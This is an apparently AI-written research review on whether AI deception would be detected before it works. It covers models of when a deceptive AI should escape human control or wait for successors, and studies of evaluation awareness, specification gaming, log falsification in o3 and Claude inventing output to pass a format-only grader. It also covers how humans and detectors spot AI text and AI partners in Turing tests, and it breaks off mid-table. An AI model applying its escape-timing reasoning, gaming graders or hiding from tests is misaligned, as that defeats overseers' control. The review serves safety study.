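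An AI that waits may also be shut down before it acts. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a reward r at every step until people shut it down, which they do with probability p per step. At any point it can escape human control permanently, but doing so reduces its total reward by C. If it discounts future rewards by 1% per step and p is also 1%, it can expect about 50r from cooperating and 99r − C from escaping immediately. Escaping is therefore better if C is less than about 49r. Because these conditions don't change over time, the AI gains nothing by waiting, so its best choice is either to escape immediately or never to escape.

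Saklakov assumes that every escape attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, even with C at zero the AI would need about a 51% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. If its chances were improving, it would also have a reason to wait. The AI with G = 4 and L = 1 can expect to gain 0.5 by trying in generation two, but 3.5 by trying in generation five. If it gets only one attempt, it may wait several generations after an attempt first becomes worthwhile.

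How long a deceptive AI waits depends on the chance that its aims will survive from one generation to the next, either in the same system or in a successor. In generation two, it does best to try immediately only if that chance is below a third. If the chance is above about 71%, it does best to wait until generation five. Developers who replace a model with one that has different aims therefore give a deceptive AI a reason to act early, while it is still likely to fail. An AI that expects to be deleted anyway also has a reason to act early, because it has less to lose. If L falls from 4 to 0.2 while G stays at 1, the first attempt moves from generation five to generation two.

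Hubinger doubted that the prospect of replacement would put much pressure on a deceptive AI to act early. Developers often build a new model by further training an old one, which he expected to preserve most of the old model's aims. Even training from scratch with the same methods would tend to produce the same mistakes. An AI that helped to build its successor could also pass its aims on deliberately. The critic asked why aims that nobody intended would be the same each time. If they differ, an AI in 2026 that plans to wait five generations is relying on models with different aims to carry out its plan, because its developer will probably replace it within months.

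## Do the abilities behind deception grow smoothly or in jumps?

If skill at deception jumps from one release to the next, people may never see a failed attempt. How likely that is depends on how the underlying abilities grow. To deceive someone, an AI has to model what that person believes, plan what to say and do, keep its story consistent, and often notice when someone is checking. Researchers have measured belief-modelling and awareness of tests much more thoroughly than planning or consistency.

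### Lying to a burglar

The best-known evidence of a jump comes from Hagendorff (2023), *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, released in July 2023 and published in PNAS in 2024. Hagendorff gave ten language models short puzzles about what people believe. He wrote eight basic puzzles by hand so that the models could not have memorised them, and had GPT-4 write 120 variants of each. Each variant had two possible answers and was shown with them in both orders, making 1,920 items with a chance level of 50%.

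Half of the puzzles tested whether a model understands false beliefs. In one, the model is in a house with someone who wants to look at an extremely expensive item. The model points to a room that contains something cheap, and has to say where the person will look. The other half tested deception. A burglar asks where the expensive item is, and the model has to choose which room to point to in order to prevent the theft. Some puzzles used a misleading label on a box instead of pointing.

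In the harder versions, the other person has heard that the model plans a trick. A burglar who expects a lie will go to the room the model doesn't point to, so the model should point to the room where the item really is.

| Successful answers (pointing / label) | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a false belief | 99% / 83% | 99% / 98% |
| Predicting the belief of a forewarned person | 86% / 94% | 95% / 99% |
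| Deceiving a burglar | 90% / 98% | 98% / 100% |
| Deceiving a forewarned burglar | 6% / 3% | 12% / 62% |

Older models did much worse. BLOOM averaged 55% on the false-belief puzzles, and GPT-2 XL 50% on the deception puzzles. A late version of GPT-3, text-davinci-003, averaged 63% on deception. Hagendorff counts this as chance level, but a model that guessed on 960 items would rarely score above 53%. The items were variants of only four basic puzzles, so the points above chance may reflect some quirk of wording. If they reflect partial skill, the change between GPT-2 and GPT-4 was less sudden than it looks. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also trained for conversation, unlike the GPT-3 models, so size may not be the main reason they succeeded.

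ChatGPT scored far below the 50% expected from guessing against the forewarned burglar. It nearly always told the simple lie, which sends a suspicious burglar straight to the valuables. This is a small example of the unskilled deception that a window requires, because the model could lie but rarely fooled someone who expected a lie.

The puzzles are weak evidence of whether a model would lie unprompted. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the prompt describes what everyone knows and gives the model a goal that only deception can achieve. When Hagendorff removed the goal, ChatGPT and GPT-4 chose the deceptive answer only 17% of the time on average. A prompt that encouraged ruthless scheming raised GPT-4's rate of deceptive answers on the label puzzle from 23% to 91%. GPT-4 was equally capable in both conditions, so a model's propensity to deceive can jump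 without any change in skill.

Models do less well on other tests of belief-modelling. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a newly written set of tests on which larger models beat smaller ones, but GPT-4 still scored about ten percentage points below people. Small changes to familiar puzzles could also make models fail. In one classic puzzle, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 solved it but failed several variants in which a change, such as making the bag transparent, removed the false belief. Later researchers found that models made far fewer of these mistakes if the prompt spelled out that the person could see inside. The models had failed partly because they didn't infer that someone can see into a transparent bag, and a deceiver needs that kind of everyday knowledge too.

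### When the score jumps and the skill does not

Researchers disagree about whether language models' abilities, including these, appear suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that small models lack and larger ones suddenly show. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models perform such tasks no better than chance up to a certain scale, and well above chance beyond it. Examples include reasoning in several steps and specialised coding tasks.

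Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple model of this. Let a model's underlying score be

z = a log(s) + b,

where s is its size, and suppose that it passes a test only if z is above some threshold. If the score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in size, four models might score 35, 45, 55 and 65. With a pass mark of 50, the first two fail completely and the last two pass. Someone who saw only the passes would see a new ability appear between the second model and the third.

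An exact-match arithmetic test, for example, gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many jumps became smooth curves when they used continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to each part of the correct answer.

Some jumps still appear after this change of measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On two collections of exam questions, performance improved only after the loss fell below a certain point. The turning point remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with two continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of small models' text, including word length and vocabulary.

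*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows that chance can also affect what a model learns to do. It compared models on adding numbers longer than the ones in their training data. The models differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as a model's starting values. Even on a continuous measure of error, the results fell into clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average. If deception behaves like this, a developer could train two models by the same method and get one that deceives well and one that hardly can.

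Researchers also disagree about what counts as a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues searched a large collection of tests for emergence, using a score that divides the total gain by the median gain between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total gain is 85 points and the median gain is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence by Schaeffer's standard, although most people would call the last gain a jump.

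For deception, an all-or-nothing score is often the right one. A maintainer either accepts malicious code or rejects it, and if they reject it, the deception has failed, however convincing the argument for the code was. Continuous measures are more useful for forecasting, because they may show that a model is getting close to success. Schaeffer's argument is therefore a reason for testers to expect advance notice if they choose the right continuous measure, but someone who sees only whether deceptions work has much less reason to expect it.

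### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a deception needs 20 steps to go right, such as 20 answers that all have to fit the same false story. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole deception succeeds with probability p^20. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole deception succeeds about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time. A model that improves from 95% to 99% on individual steps may seem only slightly better, but its 20-step deceptions succeed more than twice as often.

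How abrupt the change looks over time depends on how fast the error rate falls. In this table, the error rate per step halves with each generation of models.

| Generation | Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 36% | 1% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 94% | 78% | 28% |
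| 6 | 99.4% | 97% | 88% | 53% |

A 20-step deception takes between four and five generations to go from 10% success to 90%. A 100-step deception takes just as long but starts later, so people have more time before it works. If errors fell faster, with each generation making only a tenth as many as the last, the same rise would take between one and two generations, and the window could close between two releases.

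Failures in the early generations are useful only if the models attempt deception. An AI with a lot to gain, which starts trying at a 20% chance of success, would first attempt the 20-step deception in generation three, while an AI with a lot to lose, which waits for 80%, would not try until generation six. Long plans can therefore lead to either many clumsy attempts or a long period without any.

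Testers who score each step separately will see reliability rise from 80% to 90% to 95% across the first three generations. They can then predict roughly when the 20-step deception will start to work, without waiting for a complete attempt. But many everyday lies need only one step, so a small improvement in skill has only a small effect on their success.

The steps in a real task are also not independent. A model that doesn't understand how a security team works will probably make the same kind of mistake many times, and improving that understanding could fix most of those mistakes at once.

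### Longer chains and contradictory answers

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, gave 16 models lists of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. To test the effect of length, they used chains of 3 to 80 people, some with a missing link. After asking about a whole broken chain, they asked the same model about a shorter stretch around the gap. A model that wrongly said yes to the long question but correctly said no to the short one seemed to know about the gap.

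Their behaviour score measures how often this contradiction occurs. Their intention score measures whether a model errs more often by inventing missing links or by overlooking real ones. The prompts gave the models no reason to lie, so Wu and colleagues describe high values on both scores as self-initiated deception.

For most models, both scores rose as the chains got longer. Contradictions appeared when chains reached about 5 people in the weaker model phi-4 and about 20 in stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while o4-mini made almost none even at 80. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, scores tended to be lower in larger models, but size accounted for only about a third of the variation (R² = 0.336 for behaviour and 0.360 for intention). The study lists only eight open-weight models, and with so few, a relationship this strong would appear by chance about one time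 in eight even if size made no difference.

Updates did not consistently make models more honest by this measure. Qwen3 models had lower behaviour scores than Qwen2.5, but both scores rose from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

The measure probably doesn't capture deception. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone shows it, but they consider the two together strong evidence. However, a model could score high on both without gaining anything from the false answer. If it stopped tracing a long list of names and assumed that the chain was complete, its errors would all lean the same way, and it would still answer the short question correctly. The study is probably better evidence about how well models keep facts straight over long chains. Lying also requires that ability, which seems to improve gradually.

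### Telling a test from real use

The strongest claim of smooth growth concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a power law, in which each doubling of a model's size multiplies its measured awareness by the same factor. If that were right, developers could forecast a model's awareness before building it.

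The researchers used activation probes, simple classifiers built from the models' internal activity. They fed each model prompts that resembled tests and prompts that resembled real use, and found the direction in which its activity differed. They then checked how well this direction sorted new prompts. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random test prompt above a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

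The evidence for the law is weak. According to the abstract, the study covered 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers excluded the Qwen family, which didn't fit the trend, because they suspected its training data included test material. Apart from Qwen, the paper names only ten models. Its main graph plots each score's distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that consistently sorts prompts the wrong way counts as evidence of awareness.

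In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no common curve. In Gemma 2, the score fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.66 at 9 billion and 0.59 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it peaked at 0.79 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.69 at 7 billion and partly recovered in the larger models. Manek checked whether Qwen had memorised the test questions and found no sign of it.

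Larger models seem slightly better at telling whether a conversation is a test when researchers simply ask them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models this way and found that AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. The best model scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17. If the size trend held, a model would have to be more than 200 times bigger to gain 0.17 from size alone.

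Some of this awareness comes only from recognising test-like formatting. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which that formatting no longer indicated a test, the best score fell to 0.62 and several strong models dropped to about chance. A model that relies on formatting would be easy to fool with a realistic test.

Commercial models score higher, and their gains have been fairly gradual. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found scores between 0.76 and 0.89 for 12 models, with the newest release highest in each closed-source family. Three successive OpenAI models scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83. Such small steps are hard to measure because scores depend on how the questions are worded. Using the same questions for every model could understate a score by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose them separately for each model. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which tests a broader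 range of awareness, also finds that larger and newer models tend to do better.

Models can get better at recognising tests gradually and still change their behaviour suddenly. Fable 5.2, for instance, reacted much more strongly than Fable 5.1 to peralice's line about measurement. Models may recognise tests for several generations before they learn to act on that recognition.

### More training and more time to think

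Training can change a model's abilities a lot without changing its size. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave these checkpoints 444 harmful or manipulative requests and counted how often the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test.

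After pretraining, in which the model learned from a huge body of text, only about 1.2% of its reasoning mentioned tests. The rate rose when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning, by about half on average. OLMo 3.1, which differs from OLMo 3 only in having had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, mentions tests roughly twice as often.

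Imitation explains part of this pattern. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the example answers, and 21% of a sample of them mentioned a possible test. In the next stage, only 8% of the preferred answers to the same requests mentioned one. But during reinforcement learning, the model learned from rewards for its own answers, which the researchers could not examine.

OpenAI's o3 changed even more. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examined part of the model's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3 said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning was not the explanation, because in one environment reasoning about oversight and rewards became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

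A sudden change in a model's outputs may exaggerate the change in its abilities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that probes could already separate test prompts from real ones in OLMo 3 after pretraining. Training on example answers strengthened this signal, which then stayed stable. Across six open models, the internal signal was almost unrelated to whether a model mentioned being tested. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made OLMo more likely to mention tests without making it much better at recognising them.

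The absence of reasoning about oversight or rewards is equally hard to interpret. In an exercise that tempted o3 to falsify logs, the share of runs with such reasoning fell from 55% before safety training to 3% afterwards, and the share with falsification fell from 95% to under 1%. OpenAI's researchers could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had only stopped writing down that kind of reasoning.

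Reinforcement learning also increases specification gaming, in which a model gets a high score in a way that nobody intended. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models a set of tasks, including one with an empty instruction file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw that the grading code checked only the format of the answers, so it invented a summary of a nonexistent article. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often. The average increase on coding tasks was 301%.

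Before this training, some models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. The same stage of training can therefore make a model both more able and more inclined to cheat. That could shorten the window, because the first released model to attempt a deception might already be fairly good at it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did not measure whether the increase was sudden or smooth during training.

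Prompting a model to reason step by step can produce a jump without further training. Hagendorff added a sentence to his puzzles asking the models to think step by step about what everyone intended, believed and knew. GPT-4's success rate rose from 12% to 70% when the task was to mislead a forewarned burglar by pointing to a room, though ChatGPT did not improve. A tester who left out that sentence would have badly underestimated GPT-4's ability to deceive.

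One likely reason is that reasoning lets a model find and repair its own mistakes. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step deception about 1% of the time. If it can repair nine out of ten mistakes before anyone notices, it gets each step right 98% of the time and completes the deception 67% of the time. It would have crossed most of the window between detectable and successful deception even though its first attempts at each step were no better.

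More reasoning doesn't improve every ability that deception needs. Nayan and colleagues found that "thinking" modes did not reliably make Qwen3 models better at recognising tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared some models at low and high reasoning effort. Each gamed its tasks more often overall at high effort, but the difference was usually small and went the other way in some tasks.

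An ability that jumps between releases may grow gradually during training. Bharadwaj and Kirk could follow the rise in OLMo 3.1 because they had ten checkpoints from its reinforcement learning, whereas comparing the two released models shows only a doubling. A developer who tests checkpoints might find clumsy attempts at deception that no released model makes. Nobody outside the company could run such tests on most commercial models.

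## Experiments on telling AI-written text from human writing

Experiments on authorship provide the longest record of AI output becoming hard to detect. Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly shown people a text and asked whether a person or a machine wrote it. (Live conversations, in which the judge can ask questions, are a separate test.) Readers who mistake a machine's text for a person's have a false belief, but only about who wrote it. This is not strategic deception, because the models wrote what researchers told them to write and were not pursuing any aim of their own. The experiments are still useful here because they show how detectability has changed over several generations of models.

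### Lay readers and GPT-3

Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3 and tested whether Americans could recognise news articles of about 200 words it had written. Readers were right 86% of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model, 76% for the smallest version of GPT-3 and 52% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing.

Accuracy declined unevenly across the six versions in between. It dropped to 61% with the second-smallest, stayed between 60% and 68% for the next four, and fell to 55% with the second-largest. Readers again scored 52% with the largest model when the articles were about 500 words long. Only 12% of answers were right for the most convincing short article, which was about a split in the United Methodist Church.

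Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, compared GPT-3 with its predecessor, GPT-2, on stories, local news and recipes. Their 780 crowdworkers correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written a text 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, where chance was 50%. Accuracy fell most on stories, from 62% to 48%. Readers mostly looked at spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 handled well. They also interpreted the same clues differently, with some taking grammatical mistakes as a sign of a machine and others as a sign of a person. One reader attributed a GPT-3 story to a person because they thought a machine couldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

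Clark and colleagues then gave new readers one of three kinds of brief training. Accuracy was 52% after written advice, 53% after comparing pairs of texts, and 55% after three practice texts with explained answers. Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference, and only when the results for all kinds of text were combined.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied why people struggle to recognize AI-written text. They trained GPT-2 and a mid-sized GPT-3 on real profiles of Airbnb hosts, freelancers and dating-site users, and had the models write new ones. In six experiments, 4,600 people judged whether profiles were written by a model or a real user. In the three main experiments, they were right between 50% and 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy stayed in that range when the researchers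 offered money for correct answers or told readers after each profile whether they had been right.

When other people marked which profiles were nonsensical or repetitive, their marks correctly predicted the source 58.8% of the time. But readers who were trying to spot the machine also relied on misleading signs. They took first-person pronouns and talk of family as signs of a human writer, although both were just as common in the machines' profiles, and they attributed grammatical mistakes to machines, although people made more of them.

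Jakesch and colleagues then built classifiers to predict which profiles readers would take for human, and kept the top-scoring fifth of the AI-written profiles. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people. Selection alone produced this result, without any improvement in the models' writing, as in the 2022 argument about convincing research proposals.

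### Lay readers since 2025

Most people do only slightly better with newer text. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts, half of them written by language models, in ten genres. Accuracy was about 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Professional experience with text doesn't seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (2026), Farrell gave 69 translators two Italian stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by a person, and their average ratings were inconclusive. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that only four in ten of the nearly 2,000 people in a Villanova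 University experiment could pick out a chatbot's stories. Readers did somewhat better in Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test* (2026), where they judged who had written the justification for a choice with accuracy consistently above chance but below 75%.

Some of the more pessimistic findings have weak support. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude from a study of 1,054 readers that people cannot recognise machine-written news. But about 98% of the texts came from models (GPT-4o and older), so probably only about 50 of the 2,318 judgements were of human writing, which is too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart.

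*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested posts altered by recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Readers, who could also answer "don't know", correctly identified 43.0% of the altered posts and 67.3% of the human ones. Excluding the "don't know" answers, they suspected AI in half of the altered posts and a quarter of the human ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Their main problem was a tendency to assume that a person had written the post. Telling the models not to sound like AI did not help hide the alterations. Readers detected 44.6% of the posts altered with that instruction, compared with 38.7% when the prompt only asked for a more refined post.

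Lay readers' accuracy has not fallen further since 2020, although models have improved enormously, because it was already close to the 50% expected from guessing. Readers score well below 50% only when AI text seems more human to them than people's own writing, as with the profiles that Jakesch and colleagues selected. AI poetry may have reached that point. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers scored 46.6%. But for most kinds of text, testers can't use lay readers to find out whether the output of 2026 models is harder to identify as AI-written than GPT-3's was.

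### People who write with chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found some readers who were much better at telling AI-written text from human writing. They took articles from American newspapers and magazines and had a model write another article for each title and subtitle. Each reader saw 30 human-written and 30 AI-written articles, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

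Russell and colleagues first tested five readers, four of whom seldom or never used chatbots for writing. Those four caught 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing, and they were confident in their answers. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the fifth reader's. On average, these five experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged only about 3% of the human ones, without training for the task.

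The experts then judged articles by other models and articles the researchers had tried to disguise. The table shows the share of AI articles caught by a majority vote of the experts, by the expert who struggled most, and by three automatic detectors.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
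| Expert who struggled most | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 97% | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 93% | 60% | 73% | 7% |

Across all five rounds, the majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles. The experts mentioned vocabulary most often, especially words chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed predictable sentence patterns, lists that always had three items, quotations that all sounded alike and vaguely optimistic endings. One expert looked at names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. The less experienced readers were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone, so they flagged a lot of ordinary journalism as AI-written.

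Paraphrasing did little to hide these signs. Experts mentioned vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations for the paraphrased articles, compared with about 70% for GPT-4o's original articles. For the disguised articles, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they used, and told o1-pro to avoid those clues. A majority of the experts still identified every disguised article as AI-written, although they were less sure of their answers.

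Individual experts were less reliable than the vote. The one who struggled most took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both. That expert's detection rate fell from 87% with GPT-4o to 17% with o1-pro. Experience with one model doesn't always carry over to another. Another expert, who had never used Claude, caught only 80% of its articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones in the same round.

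Five people are a small sample, but a larger study had a similar result. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy on texts in nine languages. According to the study's 2025 version, they found Wikipedia-style text, Arabic tweets and summaries harder to judge than news, student essays and peer reviews. When the researchers explained to the models how their writing differed from people's, the gap partly narrowed in more than half of the cases.

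### Have newer models removed the clues?

*StoryScope* (2026) notes that new versions of models often lose the surface habits of old ones, but storytelling habits last longer. AI stories tend to state their themes openly, explain events tidily and tell them in order. A classifier using only features like these separated AI stories from human ones with a macro-F1 score of 93.2% (macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms).

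The newest models are also easy for software to recognise. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave language models a text and asked who had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer. General-purpose models have become good at this quickly. In a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Fable 5.2.

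Models also have recognisable styles. In the explanations that Desai and colleagues collected, the detecting models associated GPT with aphorisms and hedged claims, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with clichés and invented quotations. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the developer of 98% of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

Prose is harder to label when an AI wrote or polished it but the ideas were a person's. Fable 5.2 labelled such prose correctly only 81% of the time. Detectors also miss more AI text when the model imitates a particular author. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on text by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The detectors missed at most 1% of the passages written from a simple prompt, but between 10% and 18% when the models first read five passages by an author and imitated them. They missed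 about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing.

The experts in Russell and colleagues' experiment saw no text from models newer than o1-pro, so it is unclear whether similar experts could still recognise Fable 5.2's writing. They probably could in many cases, because people can learn to notice the habits described in the detecting models' output.

### Who is looking

In 2020, lay readers were close to chance at telling GPT-3's text from human writing, while at the end of 2024 practised readers were still almost perfect at identifying text from o1-pro. The window can therefore close more than four years earlier for lay readers than for experts. If the participants in an experiment can't detect AI deception, more practised observers may still be able to.

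Expertise matters even more when AI text is rare. Suppose an AI wrote 50 of 1,000 articles. At the rates Russell and colleagues measured, an inexperienced reader would flag about 28 of the AI articles and about 490 of the human ones, which is no better than picking at random. A typical expert would flag 46 AI articles and about 30 human ones. At the rates Desai and colleagues measured, Gemini 4 Carbon would flag 48 or 49 AI articles and probably no human ones.

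Good detectors only help if someone uses them. Russell and colleagues paid each expert $2 per article, so a vote of five costs about $10,000 for 1,000 articles, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol can check 1,000 documents for about $27. Even at that price, few people would think to check an apology from a friend. Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 Americans, some of whom read AI-written messages without being told anything about the source. Most people don't suspect an AI in that situation.

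The experts probably developed their skill by reading text they had asked chatbots to write, so they knew its source. People who supervise AI agents don't usually get that kind of practice with lies. To learn the same way, they would need reports that someone had already checked against the facts, as Smyth and colleagues did using logs.

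## Experiments on telling an AI conversation partner from a person

In a conversation, a judge can ask whatever seems most likely to expose a machine and follow up on a suspicious answer, while someone reading a finished text can only look for clues already in it. Alan Turing proposed a conversational test of this kind in 1950, and researchers have run several versions of it with language models since 2023.

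The models pretend to be people because researchers instruct them to, so these tests measure their skill at deception, not their propensity to deceive. Their only aim is to pass for a person, so an attempt succeeds whenever the judge fails to detect it, and the success rate is 100% minus the detection rate.

### What counts as guessing

In the three-party version, which follows Turing's original design, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then says which is the person. If judges pick the machine as the person in 50% of games, they are doing no better than guessing and can't tell it from the human participants. If they pick it more often than that, they find it more convincing than the human participants.

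Many researchers use a simpler two-party version, where the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. A score of 50% is less informative here, because judges may lean towards one answer. A judge who always answered "person" would give every machine a perfect score, so it is important to know how often judges recognise real people.

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run most of the controlled tests. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they found that judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54% of two-party games. They counted this as a pass because it did not differ significantly from 50%. But judges took real people for people in 67% of games. At these rates, a judge whose partners were half people and half GPT-4 would be right 56.5% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

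Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction is separate from the test itself, although some writers treat it as the pass mark, so that a machine needs to fool only 30% of judges.

### The first tests of chatbots built on language models

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest of these tests, an online game that more than 1.5 million people played within a month. Players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60% of the time when it was a bot and 73% when it was a person. The bots ran on several models, including GPT-4, and had made-up names, jobs and personalities. Some left the chat if a player was offensive. Players had only 20 seconds and 100 characters for each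 message, so they could not question anyone in much depth. Some also pretended to be bots for fun, which probably made real people harder to recognise.

Judges did much better in a small three-party chat test in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a 2022 study that Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues later extended. The judges identified the AI, a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, every time. However, there were only ten conversations, averaging 2.5 exchanges each, and in three of them the AI was not pretending to be human. Judges who were normally right 65% of the time would get the other seven all correct about one time in 20. The length and timing of the AI's answers may also have given it away.

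In the same study, people who only read finished conversations recognised the AI speakers 47% of the time. This suggests how much asking questions helps, although those conversations had set topics and mostly involved other models.

### How much the prompt matters

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public two-party test with a five-minute limit and tried dozens of prompts. Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 6% to 50% of games, depending on its prompt. They judged real people to be human in 66% of games and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to be human in 22%. GPT-4's 6% figure comes from only 18 games, but its rate still ranged from 20% to 50% among prompts with at least 90 games.

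The most successful prompt, codenamed Dragon, described someone young and slightly rude who typed in lowercase, was bad at maths and wasn't trying very hard to seem human. Four prompts ran on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so readers can compare the effect of a better prompt with that of a newer model.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 taken for a person | GPT-4 taken for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Victor | 5% | 17% |
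| Juliet | 14% | 24% |
| November | 20% | 31% |
| Dragon | 14% | 50% |

Given the same prompt, the newer model scored 10 to 36 points higher. With GPT-4, the best of these prompts scored 33 points higher than the worst. When Jones and Bergen slightly reduced the randomness of GPT-4's word choices, Dragon's score fell from 50% to 30%.

In their 2024 test, they gave both models an adapted version of Dragon, and GPT-3.5 scored 50%, almost as high as GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had scored 14% with Dragon the year before, but in only 28 games, and the 2024 test used a later version of GPT-3.5 and paid participants. Still, most of the apparent gap between the two generations of models had disappeared.

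The effect was just as large in the three-party format. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026, first results released in 2025) analysed 1,023 five-minute games with students and paid online participants. Some models were told only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

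| Model | Chosen as the human with short instructions | Chosen as the human with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |
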